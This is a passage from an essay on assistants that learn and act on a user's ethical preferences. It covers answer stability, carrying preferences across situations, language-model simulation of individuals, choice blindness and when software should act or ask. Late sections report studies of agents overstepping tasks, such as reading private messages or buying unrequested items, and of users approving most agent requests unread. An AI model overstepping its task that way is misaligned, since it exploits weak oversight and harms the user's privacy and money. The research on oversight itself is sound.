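Changing the price helps to distinguish indifference from a dilemma. If Aurora hardly minds whether she pays 5 euros, she should be happy to pay 4. But if she is torn because paying helps the climate and also lets transport companies avoid their responsibilities, a one-euro discount doesn't resolve her dilemma.

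Boerstler and colleagues note that someone who is indifferent between two options can choose differently on different days and still have a stable way of deciding. They add that the kidney patients won't be indifferent. Likewise, even if Aurora doesn't mind which of two people gets her earlier slot at a public office, her software shouldn't treat the choice as unimportant.

Response stability can't show a change of mind, because it ignores the order of the answers. Eight yeses and two noes score 80% whether the noes come last or are scattered among the yeses. If ten answers are independent and two of them are no, the noes will come last only once in 45 times. Two noes at the end are therefore some evidence that Aurora has changed her mind, and a few more after them would make that evidence much stronger.

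Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong used this idea when they brought 241 of their participants back for a third round. If people had reversed their judgements for good reasons, most of the reversals should have lasted. But people who had reversed a judgement in the second round were more likely to reverse again in the third, with odds about five times as high. Only 16% of participants said thinking or talking about the scenarios had changed their mind about any of them, and those people made about a fifth of the reversals. Most of the reversals therefore look like wavering, though some may have been real changes of mind, since people don't always know why their judgement changed.

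In a larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two by giving people 60 kidney choices in each of up to five sessions, about two days apart. Of the 1,410 people who took part, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions. The patients were now described by eight features, and each session again repeated six pairs twice. Participants changed their answers to these pairs 6–20% of the time on average, depending on the pair.

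The researchers fitted a model to each session and split participants at the median twice, once by how stable their answers were and once by how well their models agreed across sessions.

| | Answers more stable | Answers less stable |
|---|---|---|
| **Models more stable** | 147 people | 55 people |
| **Models less stable** | 49 people | 153 people |

The table helps show what kinds of change occur, but not how common real change is, because dividing people at the median makes half of them "unstable" by definition. The people with more stable answers came to rely more heavily on the feature they cared about most. The 55 people with stable models but unstable answers considered many features throughout and changed their approach very little, which fits wavering over hard choices.

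The 153 people in the last group changed how much weight they gave to the features. Models trained on each person's own answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for this group than for the most stable group. In three of four tests, a model trained on one of their sessions became less accurate as they answered more questions. Wavering alone should cause about as many errors the next day as a week later, so growing errors suggest that something drifted. That may not have been their ethics, since attention and effort can drift too.

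Even the simplest pattern, in which people rely more and more on one feature, is ambiguous. They may be tired and looking for a shortcut, or practice may have taught them what matters to them. The software should trust their early answers if they are tired, but their later ones if they have learned something. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone don't show why someone's preferences changed, however long researchers collect them, and that software will also need people's reasons.

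### Averaging, updating or asking

The software could follow the majority of Aurora's answers. This works well for slips and ordinary wavering, but poorly for a change of mind. If she has said yes ten times and then decides against carbon contributions, she must say no eleven times before the majority changes.

Giving recent answers more weight makes the software adapt faster. If each answer counts three quarters as much as the one after it, three noes in a row outweigh the ten yeses before them. But the software may then mistake wavering for a change of mind. If Aurora answers the question forty times a year and departs from her usual answer 14% of the time, she will depart from it twice in a row at least once in about half of all years, and three times in a row in about 9%. Weighting recent answers would also give more influence to the answers a person gives after growing tired and starting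 to take shortcuts.

Keswani and colleagues suggest giving recent choices extra weight when the change is legitimate, and using methods that tolerate noise when it is random. The software would first have to distinguish the two kinds of change, and asking Aurora may be the quickest way. It could show her the two answers together and let her say that one was a mistake, that either is fine, that she is torn, or that she has changed her mind.

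Asking also has problems. People tend to see leaders who change a moral position as hypocritical, according to research that Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong cite, so Aurora may claim to be more certain than she is. The order in which she sees her two answers might also influence her. If the software asked after every departure, she would face five or six extra questions a year about carbon boxes alone, and many more across all the choices it handles.

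A sensible compromise is for the software to follow the majority of Aurora's answers at first and ask her after three departures in a row, or after one if the stakes are high. Boerstler and colleagues make a similar distinction by stakes. They think wavering between a candy bar and a piece of fruit may not matter much, but want researchers to repeat their questions before anyone bases a policy about kidneys on the answers. If Aurora says she is torn, neither the majority nor her latest answer represents her view. She might prefer to pay on every second trip, or to have the software leave that box to her.

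## Does a preference shown in one situation carry over to another?

Suppose the software describes Aurora's circumstances with ten yes-or-no facts, such as whether she is paying, whether anyone is watching and whether somebody needs help. Ten facts make 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible settings. The EXOSOUL questionnaire has thirteen scenarios, so her answers would cover at most 1.3% of those settings. Some combinations are impossible, since a gate can't be locked if there is no gate. But descriptions in Donati and colleagues' model can leave a fact unspecified, which raises the total to 3¹⁰ = 59,049. A profile is therefore useful only if Aurora's preferences carry over to settings she wasn't asked about.

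### Facts missing from the record

Aurora ticks the box to pay for carbon emissions when she books a train for a weekend at the seaside, but leaves it empty when she books one to visit her father in hospital. She believes that people should pay for the emissions of trips they could have skipped, and she couldn't skip the hospital visit. The software records both bookings as "train, own money, 5 euros", so her choices seem inconsistent. Someone who simply wavers would leave the same record, so part of the apparent limit on predicting people's choices may disappear once the software records the purpose of the trip.

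To tell whether Aurora is wavering or the record is missing a fact, the software could give her the same fully described case twice. If her two answers differ, she is probably wavering. If they agree but her bookings still vary, the record is probably missing something, and the quickest way to find it is to ask her what was different about the hospital trip. But the designer can't add every fact that might matter, because each one doubles the number of settings. An eleventh fact would halve the share of settings that her thirteen answers cover.

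### Matching a new case to an old one

In Donati and colleagues' model, a stored disposition links a setting and a menu of actions to one action on the menu. The menu describes each action by four scores from 1 to 5, one for each reason in the questionnaire. If a new setting and menu exactly match a stored disposition, the software takes the corresponding action. Four scores allow 625 descriptions of an action, and so 195,000 menus of two actions. Combined with 1,024 settings, that makes almost 200 million cases, so exact matches will be rare.

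For everything else, Donati and colleagues suggest several rules without committing to any:

1. If the new menu includes every action on a stored menu, choose the action that the stored disposition recommends.
2. If the stored menu includes every action on the new one, and the action the person chose is still available, choose it.
3. If several dispositions could apply, use the one with the closest setting, for example the one that differs in the fewest facts (the Hamming distance).
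4. If several could apply, use the one with the closest menu.

The first rule goes wrong when a new option is better than the old ones. Aurora has paid the carbon contribution when the alternative was to pay nothing. If another railway also lets her give the 5 euros to a campaign for night trains, she would prefer that, but the rule still picks the carbon contribution.

The second rule goes wrong when an option Aurora didn't choose influenced her choice. She might pick 5 euros from a menu of 10, 5 and nothing because the middle amount seems reasonable. Without the 10, 5 may seem like a lot. Donati and colleagues acknowledge such "menu effects" and give the example of someone who picks the apple from an apple, a peach and a pear, but picks the peach when there is no pear.

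Both rules also have limited use. Every EXOSOUL scenario offers two actions, doing something or not doing it, and one menu of two actions includes another only if they are identical. Neither rule depends on the setting, so an answer about fruit could decide a case in a post office if the scores happened to agree. In practice, the software would have to rely mostly on closeness.

The paper's illustrative scores show that similarity between actions can be an unreliable guide to a person's preferences. Helping a clerk whose queueing machine has broken down scores (5, 2, 4, 1). In another example, an assistant can either swap its owner's place in a queue with that of a person in a wheelchair, which scores (4, 4, 4, 5), or do nothing, which scores (4, 4, 2, 2). On the Ruzicka index, helping the clerk has a similarity of 11/18 ≈ 0.61 to swapping and 9/15 = 0.60 to doing nothing. So a record of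 helping the clerk would be barely stronger evidence for swapping than for doing nothing. A designer could choose better scores, but would need a way to tell that they were better.

### A locked gate and a public park

Suppose Luca said in the questionnaire that he would take ripe fruit from a private park if the gate were open and nobody were around. Two new cases each change one fact.

| New case | Facts changed | How the change should affect Luca | Closest-setting rule |
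|---|---|---|---|
| The gate is locked | 1 | Less willing to take fruit | Take it |
| The land is public | 1 | More willing to take fruit | Take it |

Both cases are at distance 1 from Luca's original case, so the software extends his answer equally to both. The law should stop the software from acting at the locked gate, but the same mistake occurs in lawful cases. Suppose Aurora once gave up her seat on a short journey. "The journey takes five hours" and "the other passenger is pregnant" each change one fact, but the first is a reason to keep her seat and the second is a reason to give it up.

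The model can also register such changes through an action's scores, which depend on the setting. For taking fruit on public land, Donati and colleagues raise the score for social norms from 1 to 3. A lock can't lower that score, because 1 is already the minimum. If the designer leaves the other scores alone, taking fruit behind a locked gate has the same scores as what Luca did before, while taking it on public land has a similarity of 9/11, or 0.82. Software that compared the actions would therefore extend Luca's answer to the locked gate with more confidence than to the public park.

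Giving some facts more weight when measuring the distance between situations wouldn't solve this. A heavy weight on the lock would rightly make the software less likely to extend Luca's yes, but it would also make it less likely to extend Aurora's no, even though someone who leaves the fruit when the gate is open is unlikely to take it when the gate is locked. The software needs to track which action each fact favours, as well as how strongly and whether that depends on other facts. Lawyers argue from precedents in this way, and HYPO, a program Kevin Ashley developed in the 1980s for arguing about trade secrets, recorded which side a fact favoured.

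If the software knew only which answer each fact favours, it could extend a yes to any setting in which every change favours yes, and do the same for a no. Suppose that, in each scenario, five of the ten facts favour the action and five count against it. A yes then carries over to every setting that removes any of the five opposing facts. That gives 2⁵ = 32 settings, including the original. Thirteen answers could cover up to 416 settings, or 41% of the total. In the remaining settings, the software would have to weigh facts against each other or ask the person.

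But people differ on whether a given fact makes an act better or worse. Somebody may think that taking fruit from public land is worse because it belongs to everyone. Facts can also interact. Some participants in the kidney interviews, for example, cared about a patient's dependents only if someone was young. Donati and colleagues hope to learn the matching procedure with inductive logic programming, which searches for general rules that fit a set of examples. With thirteen examples, many rules would fit, including some that count a locked gate as a reason in favour of taking the fruit.

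### Is there a stable character to find?

Donati and colleagues assume that people are consistent across similar settings, so that a helpful person tends to help wherever help is needed. They admit this could be false. They presume that when a helpful person fails to help, something interfered, such as stress at work. That is sometimes true, but a designer who explains every exception this way will never discover that the person is helpful in fewer situations than the profile indicates.

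Psychologists have long doubted that people's conduct in one situation reliably predicts their conduct in another. In the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal. On average, a child's behaviour on one test correlated at only about 0.23 with behaviour on another. With that correlation, if half the children cheat on each of two tests, we can use what a child did on one to predict the other correctly 61.5% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), Walter Mischel reviewed research on many traits and concluded that correlations of this kind rarely exceed about 0.30.

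The philosopher John Doris used this evidence in *Lack of Character* (2002) to argue that few people have broad traits such as honesty or compassion, and that they instead have "local" traits tied to particular circumstances. One of his examples is a 1973 experiment by John Darley and Daniel Batson, in which theology students on their way to give a talk passed a man slumped in a doorway. Of those with time to spare, 63% offered help, but only 10% of those in the greatest hurry did. A designer listing morally relevant facts might easily leave out whether the person making the choice is in a hurry.

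Critics reply that a single act is a poor measure of character. Seymour Epstein showed in 1979 that people's behaviour is much more stable when researchers average it over many days. We can work out how much this helps. Suppose any two acts correlate at 0.23. The average of n past acts then correlates with the next act at

0.23 × √n / √(1 + 0.23 × (n − 1))

| Past acts observed | Correlation with the next act | Correlation with the average of equally many future acts |
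|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 13 | 0.43 | 0.80 |
| 50 | 0.46 | 0.94 |
| No limit | 0.48 | 1.00 |

So Mischel and Epstein can both be right. After observing 50 of a child's acts, software could predict quite accurately how honest the child will be over the next 50, but still do badly at predicting each act. Aurora's assistant has to get individual bookings right, so Epstein's reply doesn't help it much.

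The limit of 0.48 applies only if the software ignores the setting. Mischel and Yuichi Shoda later argued that people's consistency lies in "if–then" patterns. At a summer camp, one child might regularly become aggressive when other children teased him but not when adults warned him, while another child did the opposite. This supports storing dispositions as Donati and colleagues do, as rules for kinds of setting rather than as a general score for generosity. It gives less support to applying a rule from one kind of setting to another.

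Gopal Sreenivasan, another philosopher, objected that the children may not have seen the tests as the experimenters did. A boy who pockets coins he finds on a table may think of them as lost property, in which case taking them is consistent with his refusal to steal. If that is right, software should compare settings according to how its owner sees them, because the designer's list of facts may group together cases that the owner thinks are quite different.

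These studies are about conduct, and Aurora's views about what is right may carry over better than conduct does. Many of the students who hurried past would probably have agreed that people should stop.

### Preferences that belong to a relationship

Aurora tells her doctor that she takes antidepressants. She is happy for the doctor to tell a specialist but would be furious if the doctor told her employer. Describing her in a profile as "willing to share health data" would be accurate for the specialist but would badly misrepresent what she wants her employer to know.

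The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum explains such cases with her theory of contextual integrity, set out in a 2004 article and in her book *Privacy in Context* (2010). She argues that a flow of information is appropriate if it follows the norms of its social context, such as medicine or friendship. To state a norm, one has to specify whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it is passed on (for example, in confidence or for payment). Leaving out any of these five elements can make an acceptable flow look unacceptable.

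Her theory concerns information, but other ethical preferences can depend on relationships too. A woman who drives her neighbour to hospital for free hasn't shown that she would do it for strangers. Aurora might give up her slot at a public office to someone who needs it more, but not when she is queueing for her mother, because then her mother would lose the slot.

A designer could add facts about relationships, but even five options for each of Nissenbaum's five items make 3,125 combinations. Her theory suggests a way to manage them, because the norms attach to roles. If Aurora changes dentists, the new one is a stranger in the same role, so her preferences about dental records should carry over. If her old dentist wants to use those records to market teeth whitening to her, he is acting as a salesman, so her preferences shouldn't carry over. Software could start with the usual norms for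 each role and learn from Aurora's own answers where she disagrees with them.

### Preferences that depend on past decisions

Even when the same people face the same options, the right choice can depend on earlier decisions. In *Local Justice and Machine Learning* (2023), Chen, Williams and colleagues mention Memorial Medical Center, a New Orleans hospital whose staff couldn't evacuate all their patients after a storm. Over several days, the staff shifted from putting the most vulnerable first to seeking the greatest overall benefit.

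To study such changes, Chen and colleagues asked 33 people on Mechanical Turk about an imaginary epidemic with too few doses of a cure. Each person answered 20 questions. A question showed how six overlapping groups were faring, including the elderly, caregivers and essential workers, and offered two plans for the next three rounds of cures. Participants picked the plan they found morally more acceptable and explained why. The software then estimated how each person values a state of the epidemic, using the formula

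value = w₁ × min(x₁, c₁) + … + w₆ × min(x₆, c₆)

Here x is the share of a group that has already received the cure, w is the group's priority, and c is the share beyond which the person thinks further doses for that group add no value.

This formula could handle Aurora's wish to divide 60 euros a year between flood relief and literacy classes, provided the software keeps a running total of what each has received. If flood relief has a priority of 3, literacy classes have a priority of 2, and each has enough at 30 euros, her monthly 5 euros go to flood relief through June and to literacy classes from July.

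On average, caregivers came first when few people had received the cure. As more people received it, the elderly and people who had followed public health advice gained priority. Military personnel began slightly ahead of essential workers and the medically vulnerable, but soon fell to last place. Chen and colleagues say that participants' written reasons closely matched the inferred preferences, but they claim no statistical significance because the sample was so small.

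The formula accounts for part of the pattern. Chen and colleagues observe that the average value of curing a group rises more slowly as more of its members get the cure, which they find intuitive. But as long as the priorities aren't negative, the formula can't produce a curve that rises faster and faster, so it would misdescribe someone who thinks a hospital should finish treating one group before starting on another. The changes in ranking are better evidence, because the formula allows but doesn't require them.

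### Predicting one person with a language model

A designer doesn't need to tell a language model whether each fact counts for or against an action. The model has learned from a great deal of text that a locked gate, for example, counts against taking fruit. Predicting what a particular person would do about the locked gate is harder.

For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI voice interviewer question 1,052 US adults for about two hours each. A language model then read each interview and answered survey questions as that person. The original 2024 version became well known for finding that the simulations reproduced people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later, a figure *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) repeats. This doesn't mean that 85% of the simulations'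 answers were correct. Park and colleagues have since repeated the simulations with a current model, Claude Opus 5.5, and report how often each method gave the person's actual answer.

| Basis of the prediction | Correct survey answers |
|---|---|
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Demographic facts about the person | 60.4% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and the person's other survey answers | 72.8% |
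| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Giving everyone the most common answer would score 75% (59.3/79.5) on the same measure as the 85%. Demographic facts close about a twentieth of the gap between that baseline and people's own consistency, the interview closes half, and the interview with survey answers closes two thirds, so knowing the person does improve the predictions. The interview might not need to take two hours, because deleting a random 80% of each transcript lowered accuracy by only about two points.

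The survey questions covered subjects such as politics, religion, family and confidence in institutions, and most weren't about what the person would do. The interviews already contained the answers to about one question in ten, so those predictions needed little generalising.

Park and colleagues also tested behavior by having the same people play five games for real money, which included dividing a sum with someone else and choosing whether to cooperate. On a scale from 0 to 1, predictions based on interviews and surveys missed people's choices by 0.29 on average. Predictions from demographic facts missed by 0.27, and predicting the average choice for everyone missed by 0.28. When people played again two weeks later, their choices differed from their first ones by 0.21. The two-hour interviews, which had greatly improved predictions of people's opinions, did not improve predictions of how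 they treated each other when money was involved.

A smaller model trained on other participants' answers and choices reduced the error to 0.24, but it did this by predicting the same answer for nearly everyone. This is possible because the single guess with the lowest average error is the median, not the mean. The simulations based on Claude Opus 5.5 also came closer than real people did to the choices that earn the most money. An assistant that relied on them might make Aurora look more selfish than she is.

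Two studies from 2025 test moral judgements more directly, though neither tests conduct. In *Towards Characterizing Subjectivity of Individuals through Modeling Value Conflicts and Trade-offs*, Lee and Goldwasser (2025) studied the eight most active commenters on a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. GPT-4o had to predict whether a given commenter would find the behaviour acceptable. A program that always guessed "acceptable" would be right 66% of the time, so Lee and Goldwasser used macro F1, a score out of 100 that counts both verdicts equally. On this measure, that program would score only about 40.

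GPT-4o scored 72.2 when it saw comments by random other people. It scored 76.8 with five of the commenter's own comments on similar stories, and 78.1 when the program chose the commenter's comments that involved similar conflicts between values. Most of the performance therefore came from a general sense of how people judge such stories, and the best use of the commenter's own history added about six points. Even that gain may be hard to match for Aurora, because each commenter had left at least 1,782 verdicts to draw on. GPT-4o may also have read some of these public threads in training.

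One version of the program suggests a way to handle the locked gate. Besides similar stories, it looked for one that the commenter had judged the other way. For example, someone might usually condemn parents who refuse to pay for a daughter's wedding, but excuse them if she had cancelled an earlier wedding. Such a pair shows which fact changes this person's mind. Adding these examples raised the score only from 76.8 to 77.4, but raised it from 72.9 to 74.4 for the two commenters who hardly ever condemned anyone. An assistant could collect such pairs from Aurora by asking what would have changed her answer.

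The other study, *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025), showed eight language models 20 choices that a person had made between kidney patients and had them predict the person's other 20. It did this for 132 people. Everyone saw different, randomly generated patients, so there was no majority answer to use as a baseline. The closest substitute is a model's prediction before it has seen any of the person's choices. The best score was 64.2% both with and without the choices, and half the models did worse with them. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 choices correctly predicted 82.4% of the rest.

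The 20 choices evidently contained enough information, but the language models failed to use it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the newest models in the test, improved the most, by almost six points, and today's models may well do better. For now, a small model fitted to Aurora's own record seems the better choice for carbon boxes, which she sees forty times a year. But it would have no relevant data the first time a hospital asked whether she wanted to donate her unused appointment. A language model that had interviewed her could at least make a guess, which the assistant should ask her to confirm.

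## How can a profile misrepresent its owner, and what would catch the error?

Asking Aurora to confirm a guess helps only if she can recognise a wrong one. If she opens her ethical profile for the first time after using the assistant for two years, she might object to it in at least five ways.

| What Aurora says | The entry and the facts | Likely cause | A check that could expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
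| "I don't regard that as a moral matter" | "Buys second-hand clothes to reduce waste." She likes old coats. | The software assumed a moral motive because the act has a moral benefit | Ask whether she would think it wrong to buy new ones |
| "Right act, wrong reason" | "Turns off her ad blocker to support independent newspapers." Their videos don't play with it on. | Several reasons fit the same act | Offer a newspaper whose videos play either way |
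| "I used to think so" | "Won't fly within Europe." Her sister has since moved to Lisbon, and Aurora now thinks family visits justify a flight. | The software never asked again | Repeat the question after a set time |
| "That is what people like me think" | "Prefers meat-free restaurants." Nobody ever asked her. | The software filled a gap with the group average | Show how much of the entry comes from her own answers |
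| "I do that but wish I didn't" | "Prefers express delivery." She thinks it wears out the couriers, but always orders late. | The software treated a habit as a preference | Ask which she wants it to follow |

Testing the profile against Aurora's later choices would expose only some of these errors. The entry on flying will fail when she books a flight to Lisbon, and the one on restaurants when she picks a steakhouse. But she does buy old coats, turn off the ad blocker and order express delivery, so those three entries could predict her behaviour perfectly despite being wrong.

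Errors in Aurora's profile cause trouble once the software acts on them. It may reject new shoes that she needs. If a newspaper fixed its video player, she would leave her ad blocker on, but the software would keep turning it off. It would also keep ordering express delivery, although she would be glad if it ordered earlier and chose the slower service.

The EXOSOUL questionnaire might catch the ad-blocker error, because people rate their reasons in it, but the model of Donati and colleagues would probably discard Aurora's answer instead of recording her true reason. The error in the restaurant entry may be the hardest for her to spot. If she has never thought about meat-free restaurants, the group's view may seem reasonable enough when she reads it under her own name.

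### Would she notice a mistake?

In the 2022 design by Alfieri and colleagues, the main safeguard against a wrong profile is that the user "will always be in the loop, confirming the choices". This relies on people recognising their own moral views.

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tested whether they do. The researchers stopped 160 people in a park in Sweden and had them rate 12 moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated general principles, such as whether protecting citizens' personal integrity matters more than promoting their welfare. The rest rated current controversies, such as whether governments should be allowed to monitor email to fight crime and terrorism.

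The researchers then asked each person to read three answers aloud and explain them. Two of the statements now had the opposite meaning. The originals were on a slip of paper that stuck to the back of the clipboard when the participant turned the page, uncovering the reversed statements underneath. The ratings stayed where they were, so somebody who had marked 9 for banning surveillance now appeared to have marked 9 for allowing it.

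Participants caught 44% of the reversed principles and 50% of the reversed controversies, even counting people who said only afterwards that something had seemed wrong. 69% of participants accepted at least one reversal, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of a view they had just expressed. Few of the opinions involved can have been lukewarm, since the missed reversals moved ratings by 4.4 points on average. Even when someone had given an extreme rating of 1 or 9, 31% of reversals went unnoticed. People who described their moral opinions as strong were no better at noticing reversals.

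People often fail to notice when a choice they made has been swapped for another, which psychologists call choice blindness. If Aurora reviewed a profile with ten wrong entries in a hundred and noticed half of them, she would approve the other five.

Later studies found the effect again, at very different rates. Shortly before the 2016 US election, Strandberg, Olson and colleagues (2020), in *Depolarizing American voters*, had people compare Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump on 12 traits, then secretly moved many of their answers towards the middle. In a paper version, participants corrected only 12% of the altered answers they had to explain. In an online version with 498 people, they corrected 41%. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), 50 people compared pairs of AI-written answers and failed to notice 91% of 200 swapped choices. Those participants had no settled view of the texts beforehand,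 so they are a good comparison for Aurora and the restaurants.

Accepting a wrong answer may also change what a person thinks. Strandberg and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people who accepted altered political answers shifted their attitudes to match, and the shift lasted at least a week. This doesn't always happen. In the paper version of the Clinton and Trump study, the alterations didn't affect people's ratings of the candidates' competence. But if it happened to Aurora, a wrong entry would become true because confirming it changed her mind.

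Some people may notice more than they report. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, had 64 people choose between images and sometimes showed them the rejected image as if they had picked it. Participants' pupils widened at the swapped images whether or not they reported the swap, and they didn't report every swap they detected. Grassi and colleagues conclude that people are less blind to their own choices than earlier studies suggested. This is good evidence that failing to report a swap doesn't prove that someone missed it, but a wider pupil doesn't show that the person knew what was wrong, and the study tested choices between images, not moral convictions.

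The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If Aurora notices mistakes but feels awkward about objecting, a button marked "that's not me" beside each entry might be enough. If she doesn't notice them, the software should avoid showing her its guess, so that she can't simply agree with it. It could put a new case to her, record her answer, and then compare the answer with its prediction.

When the software shows her an entry it inferred, it should label the entry as a guess. Otherwise she may believe she is reading her own answer, as the people in the park did.

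### Approving without reading

Aurora would review her whole profile only occasionally, but she might have to approve individual acts every day. Software agents, particularly those that write code, already ask for permission often. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's programming assistant approve 97% of its requests. That could simply mean that most requests are harmless. To test whether people would notice a harmful one, the company had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers caught it. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

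Anthropic published these figures to argue for replacing most requests with an automated check. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so people protecting their own files might do better. Still, the fall from 17% to 5% within a session is hard to explain without fatigue or habit.

Other users describe the same habit. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 34% said they had become less careful over time, 21% approved requests by default, and fewer than half said they read requests carefully. Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as stable preferences. An ethical profile built that way would mistake approvals given out of fatigue for endorsements.

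Some requests for approval are also too unclear for users to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the request showed a command but not its effect on the files. Aurora's assistant should therefore ask "Give the railway 5 euros for decarbonisation?" rather than "Apply rule 14?"

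Programmers are unusual users, and their requests rarely involve moral questions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied people outside the software industry, who supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the task, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 pass to an airport lounge. People who had to approve every action allowed these seven 40% of the time.

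Another group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 81% of their rules. When the agent asked, they approved 67% of the actions that went beyond the task, including 17 of 23 requests to read private messages. They felt about as much in control as everyone else.

The study shows why "ask" is weaker protection than it sounds. The higher approval rate doesn't show that setting rules made people careless, because this group saw requests only for the kinds of action they had marked "ask". An approval also wasn't necessarily a mistake, since someone may be happy to get a lounge pass he didn't ask for, and no real money was at stake. The rules may have been too broad to settle anything in advance. In 66 of the 140 cases, people had earlier given different answers to two examples of the same kind of action, and 53 of those cases ended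 up as "ask".

More encouragingly, users in Anthropic's data reject 39% of the plans the assistant proposes, compared with 3% of individual requests. They may reject some plans only because they have thought of a better one, but they do seem to read the plans. So Aurora might give more thought to one proposed rule for carbon boxes than to forty separate boxes.

### A rule for acting or asking

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) finds that users of commercial agents often have to choose between constant requests and an automatic reviewer that they have little or no control over. An assistant could instead ask only when the answer is worth the interruption.

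Let p be the chance that the profile is right about a choice, L the loss if it is wrong, and c the cost of interrupting Aurora. If the software acts, the expected loss is (1 − p)L. If it asks and she answers correctly, the cost is c. It should therefore act if

(1 − p)L < c

or, equivalently, if p is greater than 1 − c/L.

If a wrong decision about the carbon box costs Aurora the equivalent of 5 euros and an interruption costs her 50 cents, the threshold is 1 − 0.5/5 = 0.90.

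| Chance that the profile is right | Expected loss from acting | Cost of asking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.86 | 0.70 euros | 0.50 euros | Ask |
| 0.90 | 0.50 euros | 0.50 euros | Either |
| 0.95 | 0.25 euros | 0.50 euros | Act |

Over forty bookings a year, acting without asking at p = 0.95 would cost Aurora about 10 euros in mistakes, while asking each time would cost her 20 euros in interruptions. At p = 0.86, the mistakes would cost 28 euros. People gave their usual answer about 86% of the time in the controversial kidney cases, so for choices that hard, even a perfect record of Aurora's usual answers wouldn't justify acting without asking at these costs.

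Making an act easy to reverse lowers L. If Aurora could cancel the contribution with one tap, a mistake might cost her only 1 euro, and the threshold would fall to 0.50. Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can stop a reversible action. The countdown would reduce the loss only if Aurora were looking at her screen.

The formula assumes that her answer is always right, which the studies of approval make doubtful. If she answers correctly with probability q, asking costs c + (1 − q)L, and the software should act if

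(q − p)L < c

With p = 0.86 and q = 0.95, the left side is 0.45 euros, so the software should now act where it previously asked. Under this formula, the more carelessly Aurora answers, the more often the software decides for her. This is a reason for a designer to ask fewer and clearer questions, which would raise q.

The formula also leaves out the value of what the software learns from an answer. At p = 0.91, acting costs slightly less than asking (45 cents against 50). But if one careful answer would raise p to 0.95 for Aurora's next 39 bookings, asking would cost 5 cents more today and save 20 cents on each of those bookings, or 7.80 euros in total. The software should therefore ask more often when a kind of choice is new and will recur.

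### When the rule gives the wrong answer

Some acts can't be undone, such as sending Aurora's medical records to an insurer. If L is 10,000 euros, the formula lets the software act once p exceeds 0.99995, which allows one mistake in 20,000. To show with 95% confidence that its error rate was that low, the software would need to make about 60,000 predictions without a mistake. Aurora will never make that many such decisions, so the software should wait for her explicit instruction, however high it estimates p to be.

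Other wrongs can't be offset by any benefit, as with Marta and clothes made with forced labour. If L is infinite, the software must ask her about every shirt unless it is absolutely certain. If the designer enters a large number instead, the software will accept some small risk of forced labour to avoid interrupting her. A stored "never" avoids both problems, because the software then declines the shirt without asking. Marta would still have to say what to do about shirts whose origin is doubtful.

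The formula also weighs every loss against the owner's convenience. If Aurora is queueing for her mother and the software wrongly gives away the place, her mother bears the loss, and saving fifty cents' worth of Aurora's time doesn't seem to justify that.

Finally, the estimate of p may be too high. Suppose the software estimates p at 0.95 for a set of choices that it gets right 80% of the time. It acts because the estimated loss averages 25 cents per choice, but the actual loss averages 1 euro. The rule makes this worse because the software acts where its estimates are highest, and those will include many of its worst overestimates.

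To check the estimates, the software could ask Aurora about a random 5% of the choices it would otherwise make alone, without showing her its prediction. With forty bookings a year, that means only two checks, and a profile that was right 80% of the time would have a 64% chance of passing both. The designer could pool checks from many kinds of choice, but then good predictions about shopping might hide bad ones about trains.

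For enforcement, p should be the probability that Aurora would authorise the act. The software may predict with 95% confidence that she would order express delivery herself, yet have little evidence that she wants the software to order it for her.

### Losing practice

Software that avoided all these errors might still be bad for its owner. In a 2015 article on "moral deskilling", the philosopher Shannon Vallor argued that people develop moral judgement through practice, and that technology can take away their opportunities to practise. She compared this to how machines had made craftsmen's skills obsolete.

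One reply is that leaving a box empty in a hurry gives people little practice at moral judgment. Aurora probably thinks harder about carbon when she writes a rule than she did on most of her journeys. Vallor herself acknowledges that technology could also improve people's moral skills.

But writing rules exercises only part of moral judgement. Aurora also needs to notice when a choice has a moral side, and she gets no practice at that if the software makes the choice before she sees it. She would also have fewer occasions to change her mind, since seeing a man in a wheelchair waiting behind her in a queue might move her in a way that reading a line in a monthly summary would not.

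The objection seems stronger for choices that involve meeting other people than for carbon boxes. Researchers could test it by giving some people an assistant for a year and then comparing how many moral issues they and a control group noticed in unfamiliar situations. In the meantime, the random checks on p would leave some choices to Aurora, and she could ask for more.

### Who answers for a wrong guess?

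Jason Millar calls technology a "moral proxy" when it answers a moral question on a person's behalf, and he wants owners rather than designers to keep responsibility for such choices. One of his examples is an implanted defibrillator, which may keep shocking a dying patient who would rather be left in peace. He compares such devices to the people who make medical decisions for patients who can't.

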